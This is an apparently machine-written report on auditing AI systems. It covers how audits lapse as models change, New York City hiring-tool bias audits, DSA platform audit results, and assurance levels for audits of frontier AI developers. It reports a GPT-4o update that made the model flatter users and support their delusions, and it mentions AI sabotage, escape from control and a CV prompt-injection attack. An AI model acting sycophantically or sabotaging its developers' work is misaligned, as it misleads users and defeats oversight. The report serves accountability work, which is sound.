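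A genuine record can also be incomplete, and a signature on it would still be valid. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe measurements from a company that monitored 3,413 public internet addresses. The company excluded 82 because it might have captured only part of their content, and 74 of these readings had stopped at exactly the instrument's size limit.

They therefore want each important record to show whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what its makers left out and why. The CV vendor might supply a signed log of 50,000 decisions with no sign of tampering. But if the log left out every application the tool could not read, the auditor would learn nothing from it about the applicants the tool had failed most completely.

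## When a finding stops being true

Under the certification rules, the CV vendor's certificate is valid for three years. The auditors visited for four days in March, and the vendor updates its model about forty times a year. Their findings may stay true for only a few days, depending on what the vendor, its suppliers and its customers change.

### The three-year cycle

Under the clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1 that NABCB reproduces, the certification cycle starts with the decision to certify. Surveillance audits follow in the first and second years, and a recertification audit in the third. The first surveillance audit must take place within twelve months of the decision. After that, surveillance audits must take place at least once per calendar year, so two audits can be more than twelve months apart.

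A surveillance audit does not have to cover the whole management system. The auditors must look at the vendor's internal audits, complaints, progress towards its objectives and response to earlier nonconformities. They must also review any changes, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires their report to include the significant ones. If they find nothing serious, the lead auditor's positive conclusion can keep the certificate in force without involving the separate decision-maker who originally approved it.

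For recertification, the auditors evaluate every requirement of the standard again. Before the certificate expires, they have to finish this work and the certification body has to verify the vendor's response to any major nonconformity. If the certificate lapses, the certification body can restore it within six months by completing the outstanding work. After that, it must repeat at least stage 2.

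Between visits, the certification body relies mostly on the vendor to report changes. The vendor has to report "without delay" anything that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard. The rule's examples include changes of ownership, key staff, sites, scope and major processes, but not a new model. A vendor that switches to a different language model under its usual release procedure could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report, because the procedure has not changed.

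If the certification body learns of a complaint or a change, it may audit the vendor at short notice or unannounced. It must suspend the certificate if the vendor seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses to allow audits on schedule. A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid, usually for no more than six months. If the vendor does not resolve the problem in time, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

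A PDF of a certificate doesn't change when the certificate is suspended, so a buyer should ask the certification body for the current status. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certification body to answer such requests, with exceptions for reasons such as security. The IAF also set up IAF CertSearch, a public database of accredited certificates. A certificate that lapsed and was later restored may still show its original date, but it must then also show when the last cycle expired and when the recertification audit took place, so a reader can find the gap by comparing these dates.

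### Expiry and modification under the AI Act

The EU AI Act sets expiry dates for certificates from notified bodies and has a rule about changes to the system. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendments changed neither.

| Document | Longest period before renewal |
|---|---|
| Notified-body certificate for AI in products under other EU safety laws | Five years |
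| Notified-body certificate for an Annex III system, such as face recognition | Four years |
| The provider's own EU declaration of conformity, as for a CV tool | None, but the provider has to keep it up to date |

Article 44 allows a notified body to extend a certificate after a reassessment. If the body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets.

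Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if its current user just keeps using it. The rule also covers providers that assess their own systems, and it will apply to the CV vendor from December 2027. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the system requirements or changes the intended purpose.

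Suppose the CV vendor switches to a new language model that is worse at reading foreign qualifications. If the switch was unplanned, the vendor needs a new assessment, because accuracy is one of the requirements. It also needs one if it makes an unplanned decision to have the tool rank existing staff for promotion. An unplanned fix to the layout of a results page would not require a new assessment, because it changes neither compliance nor the tool's purpose.

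Article 43(4) confirms that the exception for planned changes covers systems that keep learning after release. The provider must have determined the changes, including changes in performance, at the initial assessment and described them in the technical file. When a face-recognition system goes to a notified body, an outsider reads that description. The CV vendor, by contrast, writes its own list of planned changes, assesses itself against it and later decides whether an update was on it. An authority can disagree, but it may not hear of the update until employers are already using it.

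The vendor must also monitor the tool after sale under a written plan. The amending regulation, as published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans, which is three months before the duties begin for CV tools.

### Change plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to an AI medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and their expected effects. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without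 applying again.

The manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, updated it under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it clears). The plan set these targets before the new version was tested. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The manufacturer also had to check that the update did not perform worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

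Writers disagree on whether Europe has an equivalent. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* treats change control plans as already allowed under the AI Act and discusses a proposal to add them to EU medical-device law. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, say that no EU instrument yet offers an equivalent route and that the meaning of "substantial modification" remains ambiguous. The Act does exempt planned changes, but it provides no step for a regulator to agree to the plan beforehand when a provider assesses itself.

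A plan can cover only what the manufacturer foresees when applying for approval, and makers of novel systems often cannot foresee much. *The proposed reform* also reports that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. Such a model keeps its approval but may become less accurate as patients and equipment change.

### How fast behaviour can change

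In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made the best-known early measurement of change in a commercial chatbot by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-4. In their first results, the share of 500 prime numbers that the model identified as prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that these figures measured behaviour, not ability. Every number in the test was prime. The March version labelled almost every number "prime" and the June version labelled almost every number "not prime", so the test didn't show that either could tell primes from other numbers. The June version's code had failed mainly because the model had begun to put formatting marks around it. Their objection defeats the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but a company whose software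 ran the model's code directly would still have found its product broken in June. An audit finding about what a deployed system does can stop being true in the same way, whether or not the model's abilities have changed.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update changed the behaviour of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within two days. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, finished on Friday, and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it had even supported delusions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began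 to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the new version. Its standard tests generally gave good results, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time and its published guidelines discouraged such behavior. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

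OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but caused the problem when combined. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. An outside auditor who repeated OpenAI's tests would probably have passed the update too.

Users could not tell from the model's name which version they were using. Since May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that focused on personality and helpfulness. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Within about five days, "GPT-4o" referred in turn to the old version, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again. A test report that gave only the name and the month would not show which of these the tester had used.

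### Changes that leave the model alone

OpenAI's Sunday-night repair reduced much of the harm without retraining the model. A change like this can also make a system worse, and a buyer who watches only for new model versions will miss it.

| What changes | Example for the CV tool | Finding that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The vendor adds "prefer candidates with steady careers" | Men and women pass at similar rates |
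| Filter | The vendor turns off the check that removes photographs | The tool does not see applicants' ethnicity |
| Tools | The tool can now send rejection emails itself | A person reviews each rejection |
| Retrieval sources | The tool starts to look up former employers online | The score depends only on the CV |
| Users | An employer begins to recruit in Poland | The tool misreads very few CVs |
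| Known attacks | Someone publishes a way to hide instructions in a CV | Applicants cannot manipulate their scores |

In the last two rows, the vendor has not changed its product, and it may not control the model. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that when a medical system runs on another company's general-purpose model, that company can change how the system behaves by retraining the model, without any action by the hospital. The model's developer, the maker of the medical system and the hospital therefore need a clear division of responsibility for monitoring and controlling such changes. The CV vendor could require its supplier to give notice of updates, or use a fixed version of the model if the supplier offers one.

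### Findings with conditions attached

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should carry explicit assumptions and conditions, and should lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For the CV tool, such a finding might read:

*This result applies to version 4.2 with the system prompt of 2 March, for CVs in English. It lapses if the vendor changes the model, the prompt or the tool's data sources, if more than 5% of an employer's applicants write in another language, or on 13 September, whichever comes first.*

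The proposal also calls for more frequent checks on things that change faster. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, including the system's responses and settings.

Afdideh and colleagues built AEGIS, software of this kind for medical AI, and tested it on real hospital records with a model that predicts sepsis. One part of it scores how much incoming patients differ from earlier ones. With batches of 25 patients, a random batch from a second hospital scored higher than one from the original hospital 82% of the time. With batches of 100 or more, it always did. The alarm threshold was stricter, and the software flagged every batch from the second hospital only when batches had at least 500 patients. It raised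 no false alarms on patients from the original hospital.

If the CV tool needed batches of a similar size, an employer with 60 applicants a month would wait more than eight months for a reliable warning. The vendor could pool applicants from several employers, but this might hide a change affecting only one of them. The score also detects only changes in the inputs. If the job changed so that different skills predicted success, but the same kinds of people applied, the score would not detect the change. Afdideh and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

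Continuous monitoring also costs more than occasional audits. If a proper test of the CV tool takes five days, testing all forty updates would take 200 days a year, compared with 11.5 auditor-days for the vendor's initial certification. Automated tests would be cheaper to run, but someone has to investigate the alarms. Suppose software checks 20 measures every week, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is

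1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of measures. With 20 measures, each has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, and only about one week in twenty has any false alarms. AEGIS uses this correction across 34 measures. The correction also makes the software slower to detect real changes.

Automatic lapse could also discourage useful updates. A vendor that discovers a security hole the day after an audit should fix it at once, but if any change voids the finding, the vendor has a reason to wait. The conditions therefore need to specify which changes matter enough to void the finding.

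### Deciding which changes matter

The size of a change is a poor guide to whether earlier findings still hold. OpenAI expected its April update to be fairly subtle, but afterwards concluded that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Testing each change separately is not enough either, since each change in that update had looked beneficial on its own.

Testing the assembled system and judging the change by its results is safer, but someone still has to decide how much worse the results may get. Afdideh and colleagues find that neither American nor European rules set numerical thresholds for updating a medical model or going back to an earlier one. Gradual decline can also go unreported, because in the United States it does not count as a reportable adverse event. A review they cite examined 943 adverse events involving 823 AI devices and judged the monitoring system insufficient.

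The version each update is compared with matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the CV tool correctly shortlists 90% of well-qualified applicants, and the vendor allows an update to lower that figure by up to 1.5 percentage points. If the vendor compares each update with the one before, ten updates could each lower the figure by one point and all pass, leaving the tool at 80%. The second update would fail if compared with the audited version, because the total drop would be two points.

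AEGIS uses a fixed comparison of this kind. The original sepsis model caught 72.3% of cases. After the researchers added data from the second hospital to the training set, a later version caught 70.2%. This was above the 66% minimum, but the fall of 2.1 points exceeded the permitted 1.5, so the software referred the new version to clinicians for review. The researchers chose these limits for illustration. In practice, the manufacturer would have to justify its limits by the harm a missed case can do.

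### One certificate over three years

The timeline below follows the CV vendor from its first certificate. It includes only the most important of the about 120 updates the vendor makes before the certificate expires. The last column shows whether the latest outside test applies to the tool employers can buy.

| Date | Event | Certificate | Test current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | An outside tester examines version 4.2, and the certification body issues the certificate | In force until 15 March 2029 | Yes |
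| June 2026 | The vendor rewrites the system prompt but keeps the version number | In force | No |
| November 2026 | Version 5.0 runs on another company's model | In force | No |
| February 2027 | At the first surveillance audit, the auditors find that one update in their sample has no test report, and record a minor nonconformity | In force | No |
| May 2027 | Several employers share the cost of a new outside test | In force | Yes |
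| August 2027 | The tool starts to look up former employers online | In force | No |
| January 2028 | The vendor releases version 6.0, assesses it under the AI Act and signs a declaration of conformity | In force | No |
| February 2028 | The auditors make their second surveillance visit and find the nonconformity resolved | In force | No |
| September 2028 | Version 6.4 also ranks staff for promotion, which the vendor had not planned, so the AI Act requires a new assessment | In force, but only for CV screening | No |
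| January 2029 | The recertification auditors find that the vendor has not repeated its impact assessment since 2026, and record a major nonconformity | In force | No |
| 16 March 2029 | The certification body has not yet verified the vendor's response | Expired | No |
| July 2029 | The certification body verifies the response and restores the certificate | In force until March 2032 | No |

The certificate was in force throughout its first three years, but there were only about six months when the results of an outside test applied to the tool being sold. The surveillance auditors did their job correctly on both visits, because they were not required to run the tool.

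An employer that buys version 6.4 in October 2028 could receive a valid certificate, a signed declaration and a favourable test report, all genuine. The certificate does not cover promotion decisions. The declaration is out of date unless the vendor has reassessed the tool since September. The test report is 17 months old and describes a tool that could not search the web. The employer would need the date and version number on each document, and a list of what the vendor has changed since, to discover this.

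## What compulsory audits have produced: hiring tools and online platforms

An employer that uses the CV tool to fill jobs in New York City also needs a bias audit less than a year old. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires this audit. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the United States. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets up a much broader audit regime for the largest online platforms. Both laws require companies to publish audit results, so outsiders can check what auditors found and what they left out.

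### What Local Law 144 requires

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion, if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test in only three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
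- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's.

Suppose an employer gives the CV tool's score a weight of 30%, and an interview and a written test 35% each. The score could still determine who gets the job, but the employer can conclude that the law does not apply.

If the law applies, an independent auditor must calculate the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, and the law doesn't require auditors to have a licence.

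The employer must publish a summary on its website with the ratios, the number of applicants, the source of the data and the date of the audit. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that an employer may exclude some historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as it discloses this. The rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool and what evidence to collect. An auditor can therefore calculate the ratios from a spreadsheet of past decisions without running the tool.

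For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The employer may use a different cut-off. In the earlier example, where men averaged 60 and women 58, the median is 59 if equal numbers apply. About 54% of the men and 46% of the women score above it, so the published ratio is 0.85. The actual ratio, at the example's cut-off of 80, was 0.61.

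Pooled data can also hide a disparity at one employer. An employer may rely on an audit that combines several employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose five employers of equal size contribute. Four shortlist half of the men and half of the women, while the fifth shortlists half of the men but only 30% of the women. The pooled ratio is 0.92, and the fifth employer can publish it even though its own ratio is 0.60.

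In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) say the law's weak points include the required metrics, the groups covered and the reliability of the data. They collected audits done under the law while building software to help employers comply with it. Their company, Eticas, has an interest in promoting that software.

### Why a good ratio does not make a tool lawful

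Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and comply with it fully.

Under the disparate impact doctrine in federal discrimination law, an employer whose selection method disadvantages a protected group has to show that the method is related to the job and necessary to the business. Even then, the employer can lose if it refused to adopt an equally good method that would have done less harm. The bias audit covers neither point, so a tool with a ratio of 0.7 may be lawful and one with a ratio of 0.85 unlawful. Under the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, smaller differences can also count as adverse impact.

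The audit also does not cover age or disability. The plaintiff in the Workday case alleges age discrimination, among other things, and Workday could not rebut that claim with even a perfect set of ratios under Local Law 144.

### Employers that published nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

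The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool. Others may have used one but decided that it did not "substantially" assist their decisions, which an outsider cannot check without seeing how they hire. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit is consistent with either obeying the law or ignoring it.

Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that evenly. But an employer that gets a bad result has a reason to change how it uses the tool, decide that the law no longer applies, and publish nothing. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant's lawyer, while the city's fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. If the city noticed that an employer had used an unaudited tool for 30 days, and counted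 each day as one violation, the fines would total at most $44,000.

### What the State Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of that enforcement. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found 17 potential cases.

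The Comptroller's staff could identify only potential cases because they faced the same obstacle as the students. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. The department relied largely on complaints, but applicants who do not know that software rejected them have little reason to complain.

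The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and made 13 recommendations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of them.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, now has more means to do so. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities, and that its commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy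 emphasises enforcing existing laws. Neither source mentions a fine under Local Law 144. More staff can check more websites, but they will have to demand hiring records to challenge an employer that says its tool is out of scope.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The DSA removes most of this discretion over coverage. Its audit duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the European Commission designates by name. Companies can contest their designation in court. Amazon and Zalando did so, lost at first instance and have appealed, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. Because the designated companies are known, missing reports are easy to identify. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) lists Temu and the pornography site XNXX as not having published theirs by December 2025.

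Article 37 requires each designated service to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. An auditor may not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous twelve months, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436 adds detailed rules and requires reasonable rather than limited assurance.

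The auditor gives one of three opinions on each obligation: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". For either of the last two, the auditor must also recommend improvements. The company then has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it will not.

The obligations range from naming a contact point to assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, minors or fundamental rights. The risk duties, in Articles 34 and 35, apply to a platform's algorithms as well as its staff and policies.

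### Two rounds of results

The first DSA audit reports came out in late 2024 and covered 19 services. They ran to almost 3,000 pages, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes*. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the Big Four accounting firms, carried out 17 of the 19 audits. KPMG later compared these results with those of the second round, which covered 23 services.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
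|---|---|---|
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much worse than the conclusions on individual obligations because one negative conclusion is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 40 obligations, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.94⁴⁰, or about 92%. A platform with one late notice can therefore receive the same overall opinion as one that has neglected its main duties. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative overall opinions in the first round, two more than KPMG's percentage implies. KPMG shows two services with no overall opinion, which may explain the difference.

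The shares for obligations need care too. They add up to 100% without the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, so the 79% is a share of the opinions that auditors were willing to give. KPMG's figures for individual duties in the second round include the missing conclusions:

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the risk assessment's supporting documents (34.3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
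| Assess systemic risks (34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Protect minors (28.1) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided (16.5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Auditors were harshest on platforms' duty to notify people who report content, which they can check by looking for missing or late messages. For the open-ended duties on risk, they mostly gave comments or reached no conclusion.

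KPMG interprets the change between the rounds as steady improvement. It has an interest in this result because it sells these audits, and TikTok was one of its first clients. Some of the change also comes from how auditors report. Wikipedia kept the same auditor but went from no negative opinions to 23%, the highest share of any service. Its auditor gave one opinion per article of the law, and KPMG counted it once for each obligation in that article, so a single negative opinion could count several times.

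### What auditors declined to judge

In the first round, auditors gave no conclusion on the main risk duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The European Commission was already investigating all four. For Facebook, EY skipped 14 provisions in total.

EY's stated reason was that the Commission might have significant evidence the auditor had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include the large audit firms, had recommended this approach in many such cases. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) suspects the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

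Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, rejects the stated reason. Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance and makes no exception for matters under investigation. EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so EY could not cite a lack of access. An auditor can always suppose that someone else knows more, so that possibility does not justify withholding an opinion. The Act lets auditors explain why they could not reach an opinion on something, but Holznagel argues that a regulator's interest in a duty makes auditing it more useful.

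Auditors also avoided interpreting the law. The DSA uses terms such as "timely" and "frequently", which someone has to define before anyone can test compliance. For Facebook, EY mostly copied the legal text as its audit criteria and added the company's own definitions where these existed. Its contract ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook defined a "timely" decision on a complaint as one made within 72 hours. An auditor who accepts this definition can find that Facebook meets its own deadline, much as a certification auditor can find that the CV vendor meets its own risk criteria. EY's caution has some basis in the delegated regulation, which refers to benchmarks that the platform supplies. Holznagel replies that the law remains the standard, and that disagreement between auditors would help clarify what it means.

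The third gap concerns algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY wrote that it gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. EY did inspect YouTube's code and documents, and confirmed that the main factors in its recommendations matched those YouTube had disclosed to users. This is a useful check on disclosure, but it does not show whether YouTube promotes harmful videos to children.

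Auditors also often did little testing. For one duty, EY reported that it had inspected "a submission" made through Facebook's system for reporting content and found that the sender got a receipt. On its own, one successful test rules out only failure rates above 95%.

### X changes its auditor

X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting for its first audit. FTI assessed X's handling of systemic risks even though the Commission was investigating it, and was the only auditor in the round to give negative opinions on the risk duties. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from data but did not produce it.

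X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation and the chance that the Commission would interpret the law differently. It then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Its opinions on individual obligations were all positive or positive with comments, according to KPMG, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of open investigations.

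X was free to change auditors, and many audit rules encourage rotation. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. The change let X avoid criticism in the public record, though this does not prove that X chose BDO for that reason.

FTI has continued to give negative opinions to a paying client. In the third round of audits, whose reports companies were still publishing in early December 2026, it rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument.

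### Audits beside the Commission's decisions

By July 2026 the Commission had fined three companies under the DSA. The published audits were a patchy guide to the breaches:

| Company | Fine | Reason for the fine | Published audit result on those duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million, December 2025 | Transparency duties, including its advertising archive | Conclusions from the first auditor, none from the second |
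| Temu | €200 million, 2026 | Risks from illegal products | No report published by December 2025 |
| AliExpress | €550 million, July 2026 | Assessing and reducing the risks from illegal products | No conclusion from the first auditor |

*EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that AliExpress had failed to assess realistically whether it had enough staff to review potentially illegal products. An auditor with access to staff records might have checked this by comparing the number of reviewers with the number of listings awaiting review, without settling what "systemic risk" means. *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026) reports that AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it did not reflect the company's improvements.

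The comparison is somewhat unfair to the auditors. The Commission began investigating X and AliExpress before the first audit reports existed, so the audits could not have alerted it to those problems. It also has powers that auditors lack and took years to reach its decisions. Still, AliExpress's first audit gave the public no conclusion on the risk duties for which the Commission later fined the company, and Temu had published no audit by December 2025. X's first auditor, by contrast, published conclusions on duties under investigation.

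### Records that regulators can use

These audits have a reasonable defence. A Commission official told the news service MLex in November 2024 that the first round was largely a success, that auditors had worked "diligently" and that many companies were already correcting themselves (Bertuzzi, 2024). Some of KPMG's figures fit this account. Negative opinions on manipulative interface design fell from about 26% to 5%, and those on recommender systems disappeared. The second result is weaker evidence because the auditors refused to judge the algorithms themselves.

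Even Holznagel, a severe critic, values what the reports disclose. Facebook had to reveal that it counts users as "frequently" posting illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and then blocks them for 24 hours. A regulator has to know this definition before it can reject it or compare it with those of other platforms. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit report, by contrast, goes to the client.

Records can also support more continuous checks. In 2025 AliExpress made binding commitments on other duties, including a five-year monitoring system whose records DSA auditors can use. The European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding* explains that an independent trustee also reports to the Commission on whether the company is keeping its commitments.

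But records help only if someone with authority reads them. New York's department looked at the same 32 companies as the Comptroller but missed almost everything the Comptroller's staff noticed. Because the records were published, a second reader could at least find the omissions.

ChatGPT will soon face the same kind of audit under the DSA. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine in August 2026, and Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that the extra duties apply from the end of December. The first group of platforms published their audits about fifteen months after their duties began, so on the same schedule ChatGPT's first report would appear around March 2028. If an auditor again gave no assurance on the design and operation of algorithmic systems, the audit would leave out most of the product.

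## Audits of the leading AI developers

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), an auditor will have to examine ChatGPT as a search engine. No American or European law yet in force requires OpenAI to hire an auditor to check how it manages the risk that its models escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Illinois has passed a law that will require such audits starting in 2028. Until then, private auditors can examine only what the leading developers agree to show them.

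### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits of leading AI developers by how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion. The grade does not measure safety, since an auditor could be highly confident that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| | AAL-1, limited | AAL-2, moderate | AAL-3, high | AAL-4, very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
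| Access | Queries to several versions of a model, with its reasoning text and with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs and training data, computing records, interviews across departments | White-box access to all models, all training data, any process or person | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice |
| Methods | Private tests, some adversarial testing, document review | Repeating some of the company's tests, looking for hidden abilities, checking that the tested model is the one in use | Constant automated monitoring, review of big decisions as the company makes them | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, hardware tests, rewards for whistleblowers |
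| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Intentional concealment; undisclosed systems | Long-running concealment; problems outside the sample | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
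| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Achievable already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost figures are very uncertain. If the figures are roughly right, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year.

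The two lower levels work only if the company is basically honest. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is hiding anything.

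To go further, the auditor has to find out whether the company has left something out. Some acts can have large consequences but leave few traces, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. One partial remedy is compute accounting, in which the auditor compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work it has declared. If the chips could have done 100 units of computing in a quarter and the company can account for 92, it could have hidden a training run of up to 8 units. If a dangerous model takes at least 20 units to train, the auditor can rule out that the company secretly trained one from scratch that quarter, but not that it retrained an existing model, which takes far less computing.

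At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the company being audited would have to pay the auditor. AAL-4 borrows from arms control treaty verification and is meant to satisfy a party that expects cheating, such as the United States or China checking whether the other is keeping an agreement on AI safety.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers whose models are within a year of the state of the art. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to move to AAL-2 soon.

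### Three engagements by METR

METR has published detailed accounts of its work with developers. The table compares its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and its investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues count the 2025 review among the first AAL-1 audits. Sabotage here means harmful action, such as hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training data of future models, that an AI system takes on its own and that contributes to a later catastrophe.

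| | Anthropic pilot, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | OpenAI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
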